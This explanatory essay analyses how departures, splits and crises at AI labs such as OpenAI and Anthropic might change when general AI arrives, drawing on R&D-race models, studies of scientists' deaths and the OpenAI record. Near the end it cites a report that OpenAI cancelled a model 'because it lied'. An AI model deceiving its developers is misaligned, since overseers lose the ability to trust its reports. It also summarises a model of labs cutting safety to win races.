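| None | 3.3 months later | none | 1.3 months later |
| Each loses two months because it was learning from A | 4.7 months later | 2 months later | 3.1 months later |
| Each gains two months from A's leavers | 2 months later | 2 months earlier | 0.4 months earlier |

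Learning can therefore more than double the delay or turn it into a small speed-up. In this example, the shock brings general AI forward if the people who leave save every rival more than about a month and a half. This condition is hard to meet, because people who leave a lab usually join only one or two rivals. It is easier to meet when A is unlikely to be first, since A's own delay then matters less.

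Labs can learn from each other without hiring anybody. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor, which estimated that by the end of 1947 perhaps 25 organisations could have made one just from knowing that it was possible. This kind of learning makes the measured gap between labs a less reliable guide to how long a shock at one of them could delay progress. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the closed frontier by four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. If their makers depend on results from the closed labs, a shock at those labs would slow them too, and the maximum delay would be longer than four months.

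### When duplicated effort is waste and when it is insurance

Growth economists call the loss from duplicated work the "stepping on toes" effect. Their models usually represent it with a parallelisation penalty, an exponent below 1 on the whole field's research effort. If the exponent is 0.75 and a lab that does 40% of the field's research closes, the field keeps $0.6^{0.75}$, or 68%, of its speed. The loss is 32% rather than 40% because other labs were already duplicating some of the closed lab's work. If a lab instead splits in two and total effort stays the same, the split has no effect in such a model, because the model assumes that all labs share their knowledge. If the two halves kept secrets from each other, the split would slow progress.

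In the lottery model, splitting a lab can bring general AI sooner. Suppose A splits into two halves that each work at 59% of its old speed, as the example lab's did, and that their hazard rates fall in proportion. Their combined rate is 0.36, compared with A's 0.30, so general AI arrives five or six weeks earlier on average. With known dates, two halves that both followed A's old plan would take longer to complete it. The split brings the arrival forward in the lottery model only because the model assumes that one half can succeed where the other fails.

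The value of parallel work depends on how similar the projects are. If two labs scale up the same recipe and it doesn't work, both fail, and the second lab has added very little. If the second lab tries a different recipe, it may succeed even if the first lab chose wrongly. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that competition leads rivals to pick projects that are too similar. A firm profits from beating a rival to a discovery the rival would have made anyway, but everybody else gains little from it.

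Richard Nelson made the classic case for parallel research in 1961, using an example that *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through. An air force wants a new fighter but doesn't know which design to choose. Testing a prototype takes 20 months and costs 10 million dollars. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another 20 months and 50 million dollars, and a 60% chance of being poor, in which case finishing it takes another 50 months and 100 million. With one prototype, the expected total is 58 months and 90 million dollars. Testing two at once raises the chance of at least one good design to 64%, and the expected total falls to 50.8 months and 88 million dollars.

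Scherer objects that Nelson left out testing prototypes one after another and abandoning the poor ones. With up to three attempts, this costs only 80.4 million dollars but takes 65.7 months. Finishing sooner therefore does cost more, and parallel work is most attractive when the result is valuable enough to justify the extra expense.

Nelson's second prototype also comes with its own budget, whereas a lab that splits has to divide its existing resources. If each half worked at 59% of full speed, testing would take nearly 34 months instead of 20. Even if the halves reunited to finish the better design, the project would take about 64 months on average, six more than with a single prototype. Splitting would save time only if a wrong choice caused a longer delay. If poor designs took another 100 months to finish instead of 50, splitting would cut the average from 88 months to 82. If both designs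 always succeeded or failed together, even a fully funded second prototype would save no time.

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) found that the case for parallel efforts is strongest when researchers want a large advance, can't tell which approach is best and can test each one cheaply. AI research often meets these conditions early on, when experiments are small and cheap, but much less so once a lab has to commit a large cluster to one training run. If a lab splits in two during the early stage, the split could be a useful hedge against choosing the wrong approach. A split that leaves both labs too small for the large training run would mostly be wasteful.

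A single organisation can also insure itself against failure by trying several approaches at once. The American atomic bomb programme began with five ways of producing fissionable material and took four of them into production. According to Scherer, the method that looked most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so choosing one early would have been risky. A breakaway lab therefore adds insurance only if it tries something its parent would have rejected or lacked the compute to pursue.

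When economists call competing research wasteful, they often mean that it wastes money, which it can do even while making the invention arrive earlier. Loury found that firms in a race spend more than would be best for society, and that too many of them may enter. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* similarly argues that competition may produce too much duplication, though some is worthwhile under uncertainty. Duplication delays general AI only if it uses up something that the labs can't easily buy more of, such as chips or exceptional researchers.

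### How rivals change their pace

Labs might also work harder or ease off when a rival is set back. In Loury's model, each firm pays for its whole research project at the start. An extra rival lowers each firm's chance of winning, so each spends less. The first success still comes earlier, because the newcomer adds more than the others cut. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes one assumption, having firms pay as they go until one wins. An extra rival then shortens the time each firm expects to pay, so each spends at a higher rate.

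When a lab drops out, the remaining firms spend more in Loury's model, which makes up part of the loss, and less in Lee and Wilde's, which adds to it. AI labs commit to data centres years ahead, as in Loury's model, but pay salaries as they go, as in Lee and Wilde's. Neither model covers a split very well, because in both, a new firm brings new resources. A neolab may bring new investors' money, but if chips are scarce, it may take compute that another lab would have used.

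Jennifer Reinganum extended these models in 1982 to let firms vary their spending during the race. *The Timing of Innovation* (Reinganum, 1989) surveys the models, which assume that the winner takes everything and that firms learn nothing from each other. Neither assumption fits AI. Her later work, described in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), found that an established firm has less reason than a challenger to invest in a breakthrough, because the breakthrough would replace products it already profits from. By that argument, people who leave for a neolab may be joining a firm with more reason to hurry. Gilbert notes that the result can reverse when the old product remains a close substitute for the new one.

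Once experience counts, the size of the lead affects how hard firms work. In one of the models by Fudenberg and colleagues, two firms can take one or two steps towards an invention in each period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. When the firms are level and not too far from the end, both take two steps. When one falls two steps behind, it gives up and the leader slows to one step. A shock at the second lab could therefore halve the leader's pace, even though the leader lost nobody. A shock at the leader could instead raise the leader's pace if it gave a rival new hope of winning.

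AI labs probably won't behave quite like this, because a lab can earn a lot without being first and so has less reason to quit. Gilbert also describes simulations in which the laggard works harder than the leader, who can coast on accumulated knowledge. But a competitor that starts far enough behind may have no effect on the leader's pace. The claim that Anthropic's founding sped up AI by adding a competitor therefore needs evidence that Anthropic became a serious threat to the leaders.

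*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from one to the other. Under a common rule that suited all of them, they would take 69 months, mainly because no lab could gain by getting ahead. Adding labs makes each one race harder, provided that the industry's total risk at a given pace doesn't grow with the number of labs. When one lab slows down, its rivals do too, but by less. If they reacted in the same way to a lab weakened by a walkout, general AI would arrive later than the forecaster's rule suggests. Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would put half of their compute into research, so we can't use the model to estimate how strongly real labs react.

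In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings at once, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. Staff who leave for other labs also spread useful know-how, which might weaken the incentive to race. But they take only part of what a lab knows to particular rivals, so they are more likely to make the race closer than to end it.

A lab under pressure can also save time by taking fewer precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give each team a score equal to its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the second team 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, 0.4, and wins with a score of 0.5. If a shock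 reduces the leader's capability to 0.7, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2 and still scores 0.5. If we treat the score as speed, the AI arrives no later, but the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely in this model, so a lab splitting in two would usually raise the risk and a merger would lower it. The result can reverse if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

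A shock could affect whether labs stop before they reach general AI. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at a fixed speed and decide when to stop. Once the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If they can see each other's decisions immediately and know that both are rational, they stop at or before a definite point. They may go further if each learns late that the other has stopped, and they never stop if they trust each other too little. Fudenberg and Koh mention that in January 2026 Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He no longer runs his lab, so its rivals would now have to know what Kavukcuoglu would do.

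## Statistical studies of researchers who leave, die or move

In the models of a single lab, losing one leading researcher reduced the lab's research effort by anywhere from 0.2% to 73%. The models of several labs had to use an invented figure for how much rivals gain from the people who leave. Economists have measured similar losses and gains in university science and corporate invention. Their results narrow the range for losses somewhat, although most of the people they studied worked in small groups and disclosed their findings in papers or patents.

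### Why ordinary departures mislead

Comparing a lab's output before and after a departure can misstate the harm the departure caused. People often leave a lab because it is already in trouble, as Google was before its overhaul, which can make departures look more harmful than they are. Rivals also have most reason to recruit from labs that are doing well, so a lab may lose many people and keep improving for unrelated reasons, which makes the departures look harmless.

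Economists therefore study losses that had nothing to do with how the research was going, such as the sudden deaths of scientists in mid-career. They also study the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists, because it didn't target departments with weak research.

Researchers' output also changes with age and from year to year, so economists need a comparison group. In a method called difference-in-differences, they match people who suffered a loss with similar people who didn't, and compare how much each group's output changed. If output rises by 2% in the first group and 10% in the second, they attribute the eight-percentage-point gap to the loss. This assumes that both groups' output would have followed the same trend without the loss. Economists can't test that directly, but they can check whether the trends were similar before it.

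### When a star scientist dies

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003. They started with 10,349 scientists from roughly the top 5% of the profession, found 248 who had died at 67 or younger while still active in research, and excluded 136 whose colleagues could have anticipated the death. The remaining 112 had 5,267 coauthors at American medical schools. The economists closely matched 96% of these coauthors with coauthors of eminent scientists who were still alive.

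They measured each coauthor's yearly output by counting papers, with more weight for papers in highly cited journals, and estimated this equation:

$$E[y_{jt}] = \exp\left(\beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{After}_{it} + f(\text{age}_{jt}) + \delta_t + \gamma_{ij}\right)$$

$y_{jt}$ is the output of coauthor $j$ in year $t$, and $\text{After}_{it}$ switches from 0 to 1 in the year after star $i$ dies. The next two terms control for the coauthor's career stage and for changes that affect everybody in a given year. The last, $\gamma_{ij}$, controls for everything about the pair that stays the same over time. The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures the effect of the death. A value of −0.086, for example, means output falls to $e^{-0.086}$, or 91.8%, of what it would otherwise have been.

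The coauthors' output fell by 8.2% on average, and by somewhat less excluding papers written with the star. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, and their output never recovered.

Most of the coauthors weren't in the middle of a project with the star. The average pair had last published together about nine years before the star died, and only about 12% worked in the same place at the time of the death. Coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's lost more than the rest, but coauthors of stars with links to funding panels didn't. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that losing a source of ideas mattered much more than losing access to money or contacts.

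This result is causal, or as close to it as research on scientists usually gets. Suppose a star leaves an AI lab of 1,000 researchers and has 47 collaborators there, the average number in the study. If each collaborator's output falls by 8%, the lab loses the equivalent of nearly four researchers. The star's own work might equal that of another 3.7, the AI Futures Model's figure for the research taste of the best person in a thousand. Together these losses are less than 1% of the lab's research labour, near the bottom of the range from 0.2% to 73%.

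Losing someone who controls other people's work could still have an effect at the top of the range. More than half of the coauthors had led a major federal grant, and many ran their own laboratories, so the star could give them ideas but couldn't decide which experiments they ran. The head of a large AI training project can decide both which experiments people run and who gets compute. The study therefore gives a better estimate of the effect of losing a brilliant individual researcher than of losing a leader.

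### When newcomers take over the subject

A star scientist's death can harm the people around them without harming the field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tracked research topics instead of coauthors. It identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active and compared 3,076 of their narrow subfields with 31,142 similar subfields of living stars.

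After a star died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the star's subfield, while other researchers published 8.6% more. The collaborators had written only about 11% of the subfield's papers, so the total still rose by about 5%, although this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. The increase from other researchers grew gradually and fully offset the collaborators' decline by the fifth year.

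The outsiders' extra papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Most of the outsiders came from other fields and drew on different earlier research. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over funding or journals to keep them out. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Fewer of them entered fields where the star's collaborators were a tight-knit group or were in a position to control funding and publication.

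About half of these scientists died after a long illness, so colleagues could have changed course before the death. But outsiders also published more after sudden deaths, so the deaths probably caused the increase.

This could support the view that shocks speed up AI. If a chief scientist has long favoured one approach, their exit might let others try something different, even inside the same lab. That is less likely if the successor is a close deputy with the same views.

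For the field as a whole, the comparison is much weaker. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to "big science", where equipment is so expensive that only a few large teams can take part. Training a frontier model fits that description. An outsider can enter a biology subfield by reading its papers and winning a grant, but AI labs keep many of their results secret, and a newcomer needs a large cluster of chips. Newcomers can more easily do research that needs only small, cheap experiments. Even there, five years would be a long wait, since the best AI model usually holds its place for about seven weeks.

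### When an inventor loses a teammate

Corporate inventors are a closer match for AI researchers than medical professors are. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American tax and patent records on more than 750,000 inventors from 1996 to 2012. They matched each of the 4,714 who had died at 60 or younger with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared about 14,000 co-inventors of those who had died with about 13,000 co-inventors of the matched living inventors.

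Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patent output was 15% lower. If all 47 collaborators in the earlier example lost 15% of their output, the AI lab would still lose only about 1.1% of its research labour in total.

Inventors at the same company who had never patented with the dead inventor showed no such loss. Jaravel and colleagues followed nearly 14,000 of them and found that their patenting rose slightly, perhaps because the death improved their chances of promotion or gave them more of the company's resources. The main comparison used companies with fewer than 2,000 employees, where disruption should have been easiest to see, but larger companies gave similar results. This suggests that the loss of one ordinary researcher from an AI lab with thousands of staff will mostly harm that person's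 immediate team.

Jaravel and colleagues attribute the harm to "team-specific capital", skills and knowledge useful only within a particular partnership. Inventors who had worked more intensively with their partner lost more. Most of the missing patents were ones the pair would have produced together, and inventors were harmed even when their partner had worked for a different organisation. The evidence suggested that pairs built this capital through joint projects and hadn't simply been a good match from the start.

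Inventors' earnings fell more when the partner who died was a higher earner. Among inventors in the second-lowest quarter by earnings, a partner's death reduced yearly earnings by about $1,300 if the partner was in the lowest quarter and by about $5,100 if the partner was in the highest. Inventors who lost a partner from a lower earnings group had no clear loss in earnings.

This helps explain why a group exit differs from the same number of separate exits. Someone who leaves alone ends a partnership with each teammate, while a team that leaves together keeps its partnerships and the old lab loses them all. By this reasoning, a neolab founded by long-time colleagues should have a better start than one that hires equally talented strangers. The study doesn't test this directly, because it looks at deaths, which never move a whole team to a new lab.

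The effects of a departure would probably show sooner in AI than they did in patents, because an AI team can run many experiments in a few months. Jaravel and colleagues found that the decline was gradual mainly in technologies where inventions took a long time, since earlier joint work was still producing patents. An AI lab can rehire quickly, but this replaces only a person's general skills, not the experience they shared with a team.

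### Losing people or losing equipment

In the earlier example lab, losing 10% of the compute did about twice as much damage as losing 10% of the staff. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) found the reverse in the German-speaking world, where the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists damaged science more than the Allied bombing of university buildings during the Second World War.

When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varied) and stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Dismissals of star scientists did much more damage than other dismissals.

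These estimates cover the causal effect of the dismissals on the departments, not on science as a whole. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, just as someone who leaves an AI lab usually takes their knowledge to another. The death studies also leave out gains to other institutions, because a scientist who dies can't continue their work elsewhere.

Equipment can matter more than the bombing results suggest if nobody can buy a replacement. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) covers about a hundred fires, floods and other disasters at research institutions in Europe and North America. It compares 244 laboratory heads who lost equipment or materials with 244 similar ones who didn't. The first group's output fell by 16%, or by 18% when weighted by impact, and showed no sign of recovery 20 years later.

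The lasting damage came from losing specialised items that the scientists had made or collected themselves. After a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002, one scientist said that the lost genetic strains had taken 14 years to develop. Researchers who lost only things they could buy again were affected for two years at most. Baruffaldi and Gaessler suggest that a bombed department could recover by renovating or bringing in other scientists, even if those who had lost specialised equipment did not recover.

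A lab can buy replacements for lost chips, as it can for other equipment, but only if chips are available. A lab that gives up a cluster during a shortage may have to wait for new data centres, and two years of reduced output would be disastrous at the frontier. The scientists in Waldinger's study also depended on equipment much less than AI researchers depend on compute. His results are therefore weak evidence that a frontier lab would suffer less from losing chips than from losing staff. They are better evidence that losing staff can do lasting harm, especially when a lab loses its best people.

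An AI lab's specialised equipment includes its training code, prepared data and internal tests. When a team leaves, the lab keeps all of these and the team has to build its own, which puts a neolab at a disadvantage that its headcount doesn't reflect. Software is quicker to rebuild than a genetic strain, particularly now that AI writes so much of it. Starting again can even help, as scientists in older laboratories, whose specialised equipment was probably more outdated, tended to change direction after a disaster and eventually recover.

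### When a company splits

The best evidence on splits comes from the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network and had more than a million employees. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. An antitrust settlement required Bell to separate its local telephone companies from its long-distance and manufacturing businesses by January 1984. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it hadn't.

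After the break-up, American inventors filed an estimated 19% more patents in Bell's technologies than they otherwise would have (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, although it produced as many top inventions as before. Inventors also explored a wider range of technologies. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil also raised patenting in oil-related technologies, by 14.9%.

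The parent company's research shrank while the field's grew. The field probably gained mainly because competitors could now reach customers, rather than because talent dispersed. Bell had used its control of local telephone lines to keep rivals out. Its local companies bought 92% of their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer in 1982 and 58% in 1986. The number of firms making telephone equipment grew from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

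The Bell case would be more relevant if a court forced Google to separate its AI lab from its cloud or search business than it is when ten researchers leave a lab to start a company, because their departure doesn't open up a market. Watzinger and Schnitzer make a good case that the break-up caused the rise in patenting, and research spending rose too, but we can't tell from a patent count whether the most important advance arrived sooner.

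An earlier settlement, in 1956, required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found a lasting rise in inventions that built on those patents, but only outside telecommunications. Bell still dominated the telephone market, so newcomers there could use its inventions but had trouble selling their own. For a neolab, the main obstacle is more often compute than customers. People who take know-how out of a frontier lab will probably do little to advance the frontier unless they can also get chips.

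Neither settlement involved staff choosing to leave and start a rival. The best-known example of that comes from the semiconductor industry. In 1957, eight researchers left Shockley Semiconductor and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of them, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel. The industry advanced very quickly while both parent companies faded, but nobody knows how fast chips would have improved if the researchers had stayed. The eight had left Shockley because they thought its founder managed it badly, so the company might well have faded anyway. Famous spin-offs are also a biased sample, because people tend to forget the ones that failed.

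### What hiring AI workers does for a firm

*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) examines how much employers gain from hiring other companies' AI workers, which the studies of deaths and disasters can't show. It uses more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers' moves among some 16,000 American companies. It estimates a Cobb-Douglas production function for the firms' output that includes the AI investments of the companies each firm hired its AI workers from. If those investments raise the hiring firm's productivity, its new employees have probably brought useful knowledge.

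They found that these spillovers were two to three times as large as those from traditional information technology, after allowing for the size of the workforce. Firms gained most when they hired from companies that had few layers of management and experimented rapidly. People from companies without these traits brought little benefit. Wang and colleagues think this is because flat, experimental companies produce generalists, who can apply what they know elsewhere. If the same is true of frontier labs, a rival would gain more from hiring someone who had worked on many parts of a model than a narrow specialist.

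Productive firms may attract better people, which would make hiring look more useful than it is. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this using differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor for a set period. Stricter enforcement should reduce moves between firms for reasons unrelated to how well any one firm is doing. But it may also affect how much firms invest in training or research, and then the comparison would mix the effects of hiring with those of investment. This evidence is stronger than a plain correlation but weaker than the evidence from sudden deaths.

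Non-compete agreements also do little to stop researchers moving between American labs, because most of the labs are in California, which doesn't enforce such agreements. A researcher can leave one lab and start work at its closest rival within days. Confidentiality rules still apply, but they can't easily stop people from using their judgement about which experiments are likely to fail.

The October 2026 study by Li and colleagues found that, among firms that hired AI workers from other firms, the top tenth received 55.8% of those workers in 2010 and 73% in 2022. In the earlier example, a shock brought general AI forward only if the leavers helped every rival at once, which is less likely when they go to only a few firms.

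Li and colleagues also found that firms whose position in the hiring network had suddenly improved later gained market value compared with similar firms that had been on the same path. This makes the link between hiring and value more convincing, but it is still a correlation. A promising product or a large investment could attract both AI workers and shareholders.

The two sets of job records provide little information about the few hundred people who matter most at the frontier. Li and colleagues identify AI jobs by searching titles and descriptions for keywords, which doesn't single out frontier researchers. Their records end in 2022, and those used by Wang and colleagues end in 2023, before the most intense competition for AI researchers. Ordinary productivity and market value are also very indirect measures of research progress.

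*Pathways to AGI*, from May 2026, studies the frontier companies themselves. It traces personnel ties involving xAI, the French lab Mistral AI and the neolab Thinking Machines Lab, among others, and looks for "leverage nodes", small changes that had large effects later. A map like this can show how know-how may have travelled between labs. But it has no comparison group, so it can't show how much the know-how helped or what would have happened if the same people had stayed. None of the three studies of AI staff estimates how many months a new hire saves a rival lab, which a forecaster would need to know.

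## The OpenAI record: the Anthropic split, the 2023 board crisis and later exits

Between 2020 and 2026, OpenAI went through nearly every kind of organisational shock. A group of its researchers left to found a rival, its board fired its chief executive and took him back within a week, several of its leading scientists resigned, and teams fought over compute. It stayed at or near the frontier throughout. One company's history has no comparison group, but it can at least rule out some of the more extreme estimates of how much departures slow a lab's progress.

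### The split that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, resigned at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he and several colleagues founded Anthropic. PBS notes that the company has since pitched itself as the more safety-minded of the leading labs. The co-founders included Amodei's sister Daniela, who had run safety and policy at OpenAI, and Tom Brown, the first author of the paper on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had developed formulas for how much models improve with more compute and data, also joined. Several of the people who knew best how to train GPT-3 therefore left together and kept working together.

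OpenAI still had enough experienced people to carry on. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, stayed, as did the co-founders Greg Brockman and John Schulman and the researcher Jakub Pachocki, who led the training of GPT-4. OpenAI had to rebuild its work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, and hired Jan Leike, formerly of DeepMind, to lead it. It also rewrote its training software over the next two years, although a model as large as GPT-4 might have required that anyway.

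The split may have slowed OpenAI. GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2, whereas GPT-4 finished training 27 months after GPT-3. But GPT-4 also needed far more compute, and Microsoft had to build a supercomputer first, so it is unclear how much of the extra year was due to the departures.

Anthropic took about three years to catch up with OpenAI, even though its team had an unusual amount of tacit knowledge. It trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and first released one in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, which was clearly better. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. Anthropic had started with much less compute and had chosen not to release the first Claude, so a neolab in a greater hurry might have caught up faster.

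In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* called the two companies the leading American AI labs. Both also had stronger models they had not released. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, one of these, a version of Claude, helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, and one from OpenAI helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

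### Whether the split sped up the race

Some former Anthropic staff think that founding the company sped up the AI race. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) makes the longest case for this. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and resigned about three months before publishing the letter in late November 2026. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic accelerated AI in three ways: it pushed the frontier forward itself, helped Chinese labs that trained their models on Claude's outputs (a practice called distillation), and put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself.

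Zarkesh also says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh's explanation is that people who trust their own lab more than its rivals can justify almost anything that keeps it ahead. This is useful testimony about motives from someone who admits to having been proud of the work. But Zarkesh wasn't there for the early years and doesn't try to work out what would have happened if Anthropic had never existed.

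There is some evidence of competitive pressure from the start. Three people who were at OpenAI in 2022 told The Atlantic that its leaders ordered staff to launch a chatbot within weeks, when staff had heard rumours that Anthropic was building one, and this chatbot became ChatGPT. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had just outperformed OpenAI's models, and Claude was getting much better at writing code, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times. A former employee told the Financial Times that such competition left OpenAI with "less of a luxury to slow down".

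The same episode supports the view that rivals would have appeared anyway. Gemini 3 would have alarmed OpenAI even if Anthropic hadn't existed. Google had two large AI research groups long before the split, and ChatGPT's success gave Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies a strong reason to compete. The distillation argument has a similar weakness, because Chinese labs that couldn't copy Claude could have copied GPT or Gemini.

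If Anthropic had never existed, its founders would probably have kept working at OpenAI, with more compute than they had in their first years at Anthropic, and OpenAI might have had a longer lead. But Anthropic raised its own money, so the split added resources to the field instead of only dividing OpenAI's. That makes the split more like Nelson's fully funded second prototype than like a lab cut in half.

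It is harder to judge how different the two labs' research was. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models until January 2026, said in an interview that all the major labs were optimising the same technology and that most users couldn't tell the best models apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*). If so, Anthropic did little to reduce the risk of every major lab pursuing the same wrong approach. But Tworek also called Anthropic's coding models and agents remarkable, given its smaller team and lesser compute.

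If the split brought general AI closer, it most plausibly did so through coding. Labs now use coding agents to do AI research, and METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI use. If Anthropic brought forward good coding agents by even a few months, the effect could compound. The split probably sped up the race somewhat, mainly through coding agents and pressure on OpenAI. The case for a large speed-up is weak because Google would have put much of the same pressure on OpenAI.

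Zarkesh is more worried about cooperation than speed. The labs are discussing how to slow capabilities down so that safety work can catch up, and Zarkesh argues in the letter that Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI gets in the way. OpenAI had recently published its models' perplexity losses, a closely guarded measure of how well they predict text. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, while accepting that the measure may suit OpenAI's competitive position. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing firms, too little trust can keep both firms from ever stopping. If the split created such distrust between the two leading labs, it could make general AI arrive sooner by preventing a slowdown, even if it had little effect on the pace of research.

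### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever had told three board members that Altman shouldn't be the person in control of AGI, according to an Atlantic article summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them.

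More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back (Obsolete, *End of an Era*). Under pressure from staff and investors, the board reinstated him five days after firing him (Fortune, 2025).

The 2023 board crisis had little visible effect on OpenAI's releases. It previewed the video generator Sora in February 2024 and released GPT-4o, a faster model that handled speech and images, in May. The simplest explanation is that almost nobody left. OpenAI kept its chips, trained models and code, and staff returned to their projects after less than a week. Even if the crisis had delayed OpenAI's research by two full weeks and OpenAI had a 40% chance of building general AI first, the expected delay to general AI would have been less than six days.

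Carrying out the threat would have been more disruptive, but perhaps less than it sounds. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's compute and had a licence to its technology. The staff would have moved together and kept their collaborators, which the studies of inventors suggest is much better than scattering. They would still have lost time to legal arguments, new systems and a large company's approvals. A walkout to several competing labs would have done far more damage to OpenAI, but staff had no such option on that scale.

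The near-unanimous letter also hid some disagreement. Obsolete spoke to at least one signatory who later had second thoughts. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, also signed, then left six months later. If the crisis caused some of the resignations that followed, most of its harm came well after Altman's return.

### The departures of 2024 and the models that followed

Sutskever left on 14 May 2024, and Pachocki replaced him as chief scientist (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Leike resigned the same week and soon joined Anthropic. In August, Schulman also joined Anthropic, and Brockman took leave until the end of the year. Fortune (2024) noted speculation on social media that people were leaving because of Altman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left in September, as did Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph,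 a vice-president of research. Altman wrote to staff that he wouldn't pretend it was natural for Murati's exit to be so abrupt (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI still released one of its most important models, o1, during these departures. The model, introduced in September 2024, works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI showed a much stronger successor, o3, that December and released GPT-5 in August 2025.

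These releases are poor evidence that the departures did no harm. According to The Decoder, Tworek had worked on the reasoning method behind o1 when it was still known internally as Q-Star, a name that was already in the news in November 2023. People who resigned in 2024 had therefore done much of their work on it before they left. Models released a year or more later are a fairer test, and OpenAI's record there is weaker. By the end of 2025, a former employee had told the Financial Times that Google and Anthropic had "consensus stronger models".

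So the exits might have caused a decline that took 14 to 18 months to show, or they might have had nothing to do with it. Tworek blames OpenAI for moving too slowly and making mistakes, adds that Google made a lot of good decisions, and suggests that departures are sometimes symptoms of deeper problems. OpenAI also recovered. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the company as releasing models "at breakneck speed" by September 2026. GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed GPT-6 Astra within weeks.

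Growth makes the damage even harder to see. By Obsolete's count, OpenAI went from about 770 employees at the time of the crisis to 1,700 less than a year later, so more than half of the staff were new. If its research staff grew in the same proportion and the newcomers were as good as existing staff, research would be about 22% faster under the formula used for the earlier example lab. The newcomers were probably less experienced, and many weren't researchers at all. But even half of that gain would outweigh the loss of several star researchers if each departure reduces a lab's research effort by about 1%, as the studies of scientists' deaths suggest.

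Losing five people at that rate would put a lab about four weeks behind its old schedule. A delay that short would be undetectable in OpenAI's release dates, because labs often move them for commercial or safety reasons. At the example lab's growth rate, a 73% loss, the top of the single-lab models' range, would put a lab about two years behind. OpenAI can hardly have lost two years in 2024 and still been competing for first place in 2026, unless it had been on course for an enormous lead.

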